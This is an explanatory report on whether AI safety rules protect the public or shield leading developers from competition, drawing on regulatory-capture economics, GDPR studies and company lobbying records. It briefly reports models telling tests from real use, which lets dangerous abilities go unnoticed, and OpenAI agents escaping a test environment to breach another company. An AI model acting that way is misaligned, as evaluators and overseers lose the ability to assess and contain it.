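# Safety and Control in AI Governance: Telling Public Safeguards from Measures That Concentrate Market Power

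## Frontier AI, the firms that build it, and the dispute over safety rules

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns safety, which includes stoping people from using AI to make weapons or break into computer systems, and preventing AI systems from causing serious harm that no one intended. A safety rule may require tests, limit who can use a model, or forbid its release. Such rules also affect competition, because fewer firms tend to sell models when models are harder to build or release. Since 2023, companies, legislators and researchers have argued over which rules protect the public and which mainly protect the firms that already lead the market.

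In this dispute, "control" means power over who may build and deploy AI models. AI researchers also use the word for technical methods that keep an AI system from acting against its operators' wishes, which is a separate subject.

### Models, weights and training compute

The dispute is about general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can fall behind the frontier within months of its release.

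A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that store what it learns in training. They start out close to random. The developer feeds the model text split into short pieces, called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) distinguish this long first stage, called pretraining, from fine-tuning, when a developer later adapts the model to particular tasks using smaller datasets. Anyone who holds the finished weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

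An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service or licensed hosts, so the developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, but those people do not depend on the developer's prices or continued goodwill. That independence is why open-weight models matter so much to the competition side of the argument. They are also capable. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

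Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers have used compute as a stand-in for capability, since a developer can work it out before training begins. It is an imperfect one. Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it answers.

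### From chips to applications

Four kinds of business stand between a chip factory and a person using AI at work. Chip designers supply the processors. Cloud companies buy them in bulk, house them in data centers and rent them out. Model developers train models and run them for customers on machines they rent or own. Application firms build products on these models. Anysphere, for example, buys access to Claude and uses it in Cursor, a coding tool it sells to programmers. A rule that affects any of these businesses can change prices and choices for those further along the chain.

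Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon all supply AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI compares each chip with Nvidia's H100 by its top speed on one kind of arithmetic, and it misses some owners, so the rise is probably more informative than the exact level.

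OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the three leading model developers, but cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google, the third, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and reaches users through its search engine and phones. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, regards this combination as Google's main strength. Meta and SpaceX also train large models, though Pejic gives them little importance in the market. Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on models from other developers. China's developers, among them Moonshot, compete largely by releasing their models' weights openly.

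### How concentrated the market is

Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two firms have historically counted revenue differently, so the gap between them is less certain than their combined total. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put their joint revenue at a rate of about $105 billion a year and cited an outside estimate of nearly $200 billion for all generative AI, so the two firms earn roughly half of the revenue. They also raised $217 billion in the first six months of the year, or 43% of all startup funding worldwide, according to Crunchbase data in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026).

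Pejic goes further and argues that Anthropic's stock market debut in November left only Anthropic and Google in the race, because OpenAI now has a harder path to public capital. That seems premature. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, about as fast as Anthropic's, so it is safer to count three leading developers. Pejic also cites a figure that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, but it comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and leaves out much of what Google sells inside its office software and cloud packages.

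Training costs help explain why so few firms build frontier models. Vipra and Korinek point out that a frontier model costs a great deal to train but very little to provide to each additional customer. If training costs F, each unit of use costs c, and the developer sells q units, the average cost of a unit is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. A $1 billion training run adds a dollar to the cost of each unit if the developer sells a billion units, and ten cents if it sells ten billion. The larger seller can therefore undercut the smaller one and still make money. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

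Firms in a concentrated market may still lack market power, which is the ability to keep prices up or terms poor without losing customers to rivals. Prices fell in 2026, which is evidence against such power. In *AI交易裂缝扩大*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 许 writes that an index of the prices customers actually pay for Anthropic's tokens fell from over $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 later in the autumn. In late July, OpenAI cut the prices of two models by up to 80% within three days of Moonshot releasing the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Some buyers are also large enough to bargain, since two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

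Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute is currently outside the top developers' control, but warns that their share may grow much larger within a few years. The market at the end of 2026 has few leaders, very high entry costs and real price competition, and much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models. A safety rule that removed those models, or the firms that make them, would reduce competition more than one would expect from counting companies.

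### The dispute

Put simply, some people argue that a few models can do grave harm and that governments need binding rules for them. Others respond that the firms asking for such rules would gain from them.

The case for binding rules begins with incentives, because a developer that skips an expensive test keeps the savings, while strangers bear most of the loss if someone misuses the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) provides evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks. Testing has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous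 ability may go unnoticed. Most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary. However, the report recommends no particular policy, and its findings establish a problem but do not show that a license, a test or a limit on open weights would solve it.

Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) describes reports that OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a closed test environment and breached another AI company, Hugging Face. In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled a model release over safety concerns. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that voluntary commitments cannot reliably keep developers' decisions in line with the public interest.

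On the other side, critics voice an old suspicion of companies that ask for regulation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, and took the pleas as a sign that the builders do not trust themselves to control their own work. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes that column and suggests, in a single line, another explanation, that the companies may want rules that cement their position and block new competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, adds that the large American developers have raised these alarms while low-priced open-weight models from China are cutting into their business.

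Critics who share this suspicion want different things. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a newspaper column, likens the AI companies to the airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. The column is warning of regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence bends the policy that governs it away from the public interest. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, has the same worry but argues for better rules. Noah calls President Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, and also objects to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. Critics can distrust the companies' motives and still want strict rules, because a commercial motive is a good reason to read a proposal closely but does not reduce the danger.

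The dispute over safety rules predates most of the models it concerns. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability, and that September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed their own licensing framework. Critics objected that licenses would favor the firms best able to obtain them. By autumn 2026 the companies' proposals had turned to the pace of development and to common standards. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and nine days later OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House on September 29. News came the next day that the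 Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

### How one rule can do both

In this report, an incumbent is a firm already established in a market, mainly one of the largest frontier developers or cloud companies. A safeguard is a measure that reduces the chance or size of a stated harm to the public. An entry restriction limits who may build, release or use models. For example, a duty to report serious accidents is a safeguard that need not keep anyone out, while a fixed quota of licenses issued without regard to danger is an entry restriction that protects only the license holders. Many AI proposals are both safeguards and entry restrictions.

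Suppose a country requires an independent laboratory to check, before release, whether each new general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer pays $20 million for each check. One check takes 0.05% of yearly revenue for an incumbent with $40 billion in revenue and 40% for a newcomer with $50 million.

Suppose ten newcomers each plan to release a model. Six have harmless models but give up because they cannot afford the check. The other four pay for it. The laboratory finds that one of their models would give a novice real help with a pathogen, and the government blocks it. The rule has worked as a safeguard because it kept a dangerous model from the public. It has also restricted entry. The incumbents face three new rivals instead of ten, so they may be able to charge more. The rule has both effects whether the incumbents lobbied for it because they feared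 an epidemic or because they feared the newcomers.

If the government paid for the checks out of taxes, or exempted models too weak to give any such help, the laboratory would still catch the dangerous model, and most or all of the six harmless ones would reach the market. In this example the check protects the public, and most of the damage to competition comes from who has to pay for it and which models need it.

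## How a safety rule can shield established firms from competition

A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Economists worked out most of this idea between 1971 and 1984, using cases from trucking, oil and coal. Researchers have since measured how rules affected firms of different sizes. Some rules coincided with large drops in the number of new firms entering a market, although one of the best-documented effects mostly faded within a year.

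### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. The idea grew out of his earlier work with Claire Friedland on electric utilities, which found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022).

A government can help an industry by giving it money, keeping out new firms, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and used US quotas on imported oil to explain why. The quotas cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered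 refining to collect it, while the quotas kept the gains with the firms already in the industry.

Voters greatly outnumber refiners, but Stigler argued that compact groups organize more easily than large, scattered ones, an idea ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. The $5 billion came to roughly $25 a year for each American, too little for most people to campaign about.

The truck weight limits that Stigler studied are closer to a safety rule. Heavy trucks damage roads, and by the early 1930s every US state limited their weight. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A given load damages the road equally in either case, but a truck linking two stations competes with the railroad.

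Stigler then compared the limits across states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Looser limits on better roads are what one would expect if legislators also cared about road damage, so the rules seem to have served both the railroads and the public.

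That makes Stigler's general claim too strong, and an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as his article's main weakness. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, takes a more moderate view. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports his point that rules with real health or safety benefits can still reduce competition. This version of the theory matters most for AI.

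### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and expected businesses to oppose the expensive ones. Instead, some industry representatives feared that his office would succeed in getting rid of those rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

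The two groups want different things from the law, and its details reflect the difference. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), points out that bootleggers would oppose a ban on drinking on Sundays, since they want less competition but just as much drinking. Yandle's best example from real legislation is the US Clean Air Act of 1977. It required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement. So did producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States, because a limit on emissions would have let plants comply by buying cleaner coal from the West.

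Protecting incumbents can make the public less safe. Yandle notes that companies with government permits to sell insecticides benefit when environmental groups oppose easier approval of new products, some of which are less dangerous than those already on sale.

Yandle's theory explains how a rule attracts enough support to pass, but not whether the rule is good, since the Baptists may be right about the harm. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, applies the theory to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers, and accepts that many advocates are sincere. Like Stokel-Walker, it points to pressure on these developers from cheaper rivals, and it adds that legislators depend on the same developers for technical advice.

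That is a plausible account of the incentives, but R Street offers no measurements of any AI rule. It also says that its conclusion holds however large the risks are, and proposes replacing public regulation with private governance, such as insurance and voluntary standards. The size of the risks surely matters, because a private standard that satisfies a developer and its customers may do little for the strangers who would bear most of the loss.

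### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, show that a firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. By contrast, a firm that tries to drive out rivals by selling below cost loses money at once and may never recover it. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

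Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. A rule adds an amount ΔMC to what it costs the small firms to supply one more unit. They cut back, and the dominant firm can then sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. For a small change, the rise in price is

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + E_D ÷ ((1 − s) × E_S)]

where s is the dominant firm's share of the market, E_D is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and E_S is the percentage by which the small firms increase their supply when the price rises by 1%. The dominant firm gains if Δp is larger than the increase in its own average cost.

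Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, E_D is 0.5 and E_S is 2. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' unit costs lets the dominant firm charge about 62 cents more. If the dominant firm spends 20 cents a unit on complying, it gains 42 cents on every unit it sells. Now suppose customers can easily switch to a product the rule doesn't cover, so E_D is 5. The price rises by only 14 cents, and the dominant firm loses 6 cents a unit. A developer of closed models would gain much less from a costly rule if its customers could switch to open-weight models the rule doesn't cover.

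Like the cost of training a model, many compliance costs don't depend on how much a firm sells. A yearly audit fee doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives the firms that stay in the market no direct reason to raise their prices. It helps an incumbent mainly by making rivals leave or discouraging new ones from entering. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, make the related point that entry is worthwhile only if a newcomer can cover its whole average cost.

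Salop and colleagues also show that a rule can raise profits across a whole industry. If it increases the cost of producing the most expensive units, the market price rises for every unit, and firms may gain more from the higher price than they lose in costs. The effect resembles an agreement among competitors to produce less. They add that a rule may raise both producers' profits and consumers' welfare, so evidence that an industry gained doesn't prove that the public lost.

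### Who bears a fixed cost

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with $50 million in revenue and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. If both would otherwise keep 15% of their revenue as profit, the smaller firm loses two-thirds of its profit and the larger one loses about 0.3%.

Legislators often respond by exempting small firms. The table below shows how profits change if the law exempts firms with less than $100 million in revenue.

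| Yearly revenue | Profit before the law | Profit if everyone must comply | Profit with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $99 million | $14.85 million | $9.85 million | $14.85 million |
| $101 million | $15.15 million | $10.15 million | $10.15 million |
| $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.495 billion | $1.495 billion |

The exemption fully protects the smallest firm. But a firm that grows from $99 million to $101 million loses nearly a third of its profit, and must grow to about $133 million to earn as much as it did just below the threshold. Some firms will stay small as a result. The incumbent's position hardly changes, except that its most likely challengers now have a reason to stop growing.

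Exemptions of this kind are common, partly because small firms have political influence too. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. So regulation doesn't always favor the biggest firms. But an exemption can shrink over time. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold for frontier models will come to cover smaller firms as the technology advances.

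Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) looked for this pattern across the US economy in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They assessed how far each of 19,636 work tasks involves complying with regulation. They then used pay and staffing records from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

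The share was highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% greater than at the smallest firms and 18% greater than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the low share at small firms to exemptions, and the falling share above 500 employees to fixed costs, because large firms can hand the work to specialists. They found no sign that differences in enforcement explained the pattern. Their figures cover only existing firms and omit much of the one-time cost of setting up a compliance system, so they probably understate the barrier to newcomers.

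Many French labor regulations apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below that size. These firms also increased their innovation less when demand for their products grew. A successful invention would help such a firm grow, which would bring it under the regulations.

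Aghion and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the French data to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The working-paper version estimates that the regulations reduce innovation by about 5.4% and welfare by the equivalent of 2.2% of consumption. These figures depend on the model, whereas the dip below 50 employees is visible in the data. The harm was confined to incremental innovation. A Cato Institute research brief suggests that a firm willing to cross the threshold aims for a breakthrough that would take it well past 50 employees. If AI developers behaved in the same way, a threshold would hold back gradual improvement by mid-sized firms more than radical new methods.

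### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how organizations collect, share and use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Because it applies to almost every firm that handles Europeans' data, economists could use it to study how a broad rule affects large and small companies.

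Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other technology. Throughout 2018, they used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average website used 15% fewer vendors. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

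Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept the large vendors because they had better products or seemed a smaller legal risk. Fixed compliance costs may have had little to do with it. A small vendor could therefore comply fully with the law and still lose customers. A hospital choosing an AI model under a new safety law might well likewise prefer a famous developer to an equally careful newcomer.

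By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was the exception. Websites' use of advertising vendors initially fell by 24% and was still down 6% at the end of the year, while concentration in advertising initially rose by 25.3% and was still up 6.3%.

The recovery has at least two possible explanations. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could safely go back to their old vendors. Websites had also been adding vendors for more than a decade, and this growth could hide a lasting loss. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to separate the two explanations. Their figures for the first week are more reliable, because three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline, far too fast for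 a gradual trend. But those figures don't measure prices, so we can't use them to determine whether Google or Facebook gained market power.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects among phone apps. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

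Most of the apps that left had few users, so people probably didn't miss them much. The apps that never appeared matter more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. If they were good at it, a costly rule would mostly stop apps that nobody wanted, but the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. If success in AI is equally hard to predict, a rule that keeps out many small developers will probably keep out some very good ones.

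Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps left because of the law. This is a serious problem because the GDPR covers any developer who handles Europeans' data, wherever that developer is based, and so left few unaffected apps for comparison. Janßen and colleagues have some evidence that Google's own policies were not to blame, since the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But their Apple data only cover new apps, so their estimate for entry is stronger than the one for apps leaving. The data also end five quarters after the law took effect, so their estimate of the long-run loss to consumers comes from a model, which doesn't allow for a later recovery like the one among web vendors.

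### When a rule is worth its cost to competition

These researchers all measured costs, but a rule that reduces entry can still be worth having. Trebbi and colleagues don't study benefits. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend, and they accept that the law may have privacy benefits their estimate doesn't count. Conversable Economist gives drug approval as an example of the same trade-off. Large companies can far more easily afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective, but patients may still be better off than with unproven drugs.

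Suppose an AI safety rule costs the public $2 billion a year through higher prices and products that never reach the market, and that the accident it is meant to prevent would do $500 billion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by more than 0.4 percentage points, since 0.4% of $500 billion is $2 billion. If the accident would do $5 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.04 points. Studies of compliance costs can help estimate the $2 billion, but they don't measure how much a particular test or license would reduce the danger, which is what most of the disagreement over AI rules is about.

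Industry influence can also weaken rules. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms push regulation below the level that the public interest requires. A large AI developer might prefer a strict license that keeps out rivals, or it might prefer a vague duty that costs nothing and heads off a stricter law. R Street similarly says that some firms get involved in policymaking because they expect harsher rules if they don't. Missing tests and weak penalties can therefore be signs of capture, as can barriers to entry.

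Weak enforcement can have causes other than capture, such as a lack of resources. In a survey of privacy regulators in 30 European countries, which Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Those shortages alone may have left parts of the GDPR unenforced.

Privacy and labor laws are poor models for rules about catastrophic harm. If an app misuses someone's data, a court can order compensation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should mostly rely on general law of this kind, because laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established firms. That works best when the harm is limited and the company responsible can pay for it. No AI developer could compensate the victims of an epidemic, so the case for acting before the harm occurs is much stronger, even if doing so reduces competition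 somewhat.

AI safety rules may also affect entry more or less than the GDPR did. One person can build an app, and a few thousand dollars in legal fees can be reason enough for that person to give up. A developer that spends $1 billion to train a frontier model would hardly notice another $5 million a year, and the training cost already keeps out almost everyone. The same $5 million could bankrupt a small firm that adapts an existing model for, say, medical records. The GDPR studies are therefore a better guide to broad rules that reach thousands of small developers than to narrow rules that apply only to frontier developers. They are also a poor guide to approval requirements and bans, which can keep a developer out of the market regardless of how much it can pay.

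## What AI companies have lobbied for, and what that shows

Company positions since 2024 only partly fit the theory that large AI developers want safety rules in order to shut out competitors. If the theory were right, we would expect large developers to back binding rules and smaller ones to resist them. But most of the largest developers fought the first major bill, and they have since split. Anthropic has asked for steadily stricter rules, while OpenAI's president and some of its investors have paid for a campaign for lighter ones.

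### Positions on the main bills

California's SB 1047 (2024) was the first major US bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on frontier developers. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over a catastrophe. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and legislators made several of them, dropping a planned state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

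Two narrower laws followed in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Meanwhile, several companies asked Congress for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. One version would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rule to replace them. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

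The table lists the companies' clearest public positions, most of which they stated in letters or public statements. Companies that supported preemption usually wanted fewer rules, so support in that row means the opposite of support in the others.

| Measure | Backed it | Mixed or changing position | Opposed it or sought to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Elon Musk, owner of the developer xAI; a few startup founders | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Meta; the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator; many startups |
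| Federal preemption (from 2025) | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz | | Anthropic (on the ten-year version) |
| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count; Meta, which praised the law once Newsom had signed it | Andreessen Horowitz; trade groups to which Google belongs |
| RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | | Anthropic and OpenAI, which both welcomed the final version | Andreessen Horowitz; the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and the smaller firm Hugging Face |
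| Binding federal rules (2026) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | OpenAI, which asked for strict limits while its president funded a campaign for light regulation | Andreessen Horowitz's founders; industry groups, on a House draft |

The House draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it, so it is hard to describe as a bill the companies wrote for themselves.

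Three of the largest AI developers opposed SB 1047, as one would expect from the economics of raising rivals' costs. The bill's costs fell on firms that could spend $100 million on a single model, and it spared nearly all of their smaller rivals. The opposition disproves the claim that big firms always welcome regulation, but it isn't evidence of how they would respond to a rule that fell harder on their rivals.

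Smaller firms match the prediction better, although most of the startups that opposed SB 1047 would never have trained a model expensive enough to be covered by it. They had an indirect reason to worry, because many build on open-weight models, and Meta warned that the bill would discourage developers from releasing such models. It's also difficult to know what small developers want, because investors often speak for them. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, says it defends small technology companies, but it also owns shares in OpenAI.

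### What experts and researchers have found

In early 2024, before the fight over SB 1047, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, examined industry influence on US policy. They held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert looked at a list of ways to influence policy and picked out the ones that mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

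| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Drawing on executives' prestige and technical reputation | 7 |
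| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Experts in Europe described attempts to soften the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and in two of those the expert doubted it was happening. One reasoned that developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses and so had little to protect. That reason no longer holds now that Anthropic and OpenAI take in billions of dollars a quarter. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a fair point about frontier developers, but not about the smaller firms that adapt existing models.

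A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. California's SB 53 could work this way, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published safety frameworks before the law required them to.

Wei and colleagues use the word "capture" only when a policy harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Successful lobbying for a good rule doesn't count, and neither does failed lobbying for a bad one. By this definition, the veto of SB 1047 was capture only if lobbying caused it and the bill would have served the public. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because a law covering only the largest models would give people a false sense of security. Whether he was right depends on how dangerous smaller models are and on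 what one wants from regulation, for which the experts named 14 different goals. At the time they spoke, most of them did not think that US policy had been captured.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, puts more weight on the danger of heavy rules. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it. Dickinson takes three reasons for this from Metcalf's paper: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The argument is persuasive that AI regulation is vulnerable to capture, but a regulator that depends on companies for its facts could as easily end up with a rule that is too weak as with one that shuts out competitors.

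*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to count capture in AI. It lists 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. They recorded 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. Influence over debate and evasion of the law were the most common groups. In 49 articles someone also offered a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape.

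Those justifications are all arguments for less regulation, which supports the experts' fear of weak rules. The totals are harder to interpret. The two readers at first marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection that researchers had built out of an interest in capture, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. The list of mechanisms is also broad, including breaking copyright law and exaggerating what AI can do. Birhane and colleagues say they did not test whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. By the stricter definition, they counted attempts at influence and some lawbreaking, so their figures don't measure how much AI policy companies have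 captured.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending gives a better idea of what people in the industry want enough to pay for. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The cryptocurrency industry spent $170 million in the same elections, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

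The two main networks disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national law in place of state laws. Its largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with it, on the condition that none of that money go to elections.

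Groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million for groups opposed to heavy regulation, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). The larger figure includes populist groups as well as safety groups, so we can't assume it all came from Anthropic. Donors have committed more than the groups have spent. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

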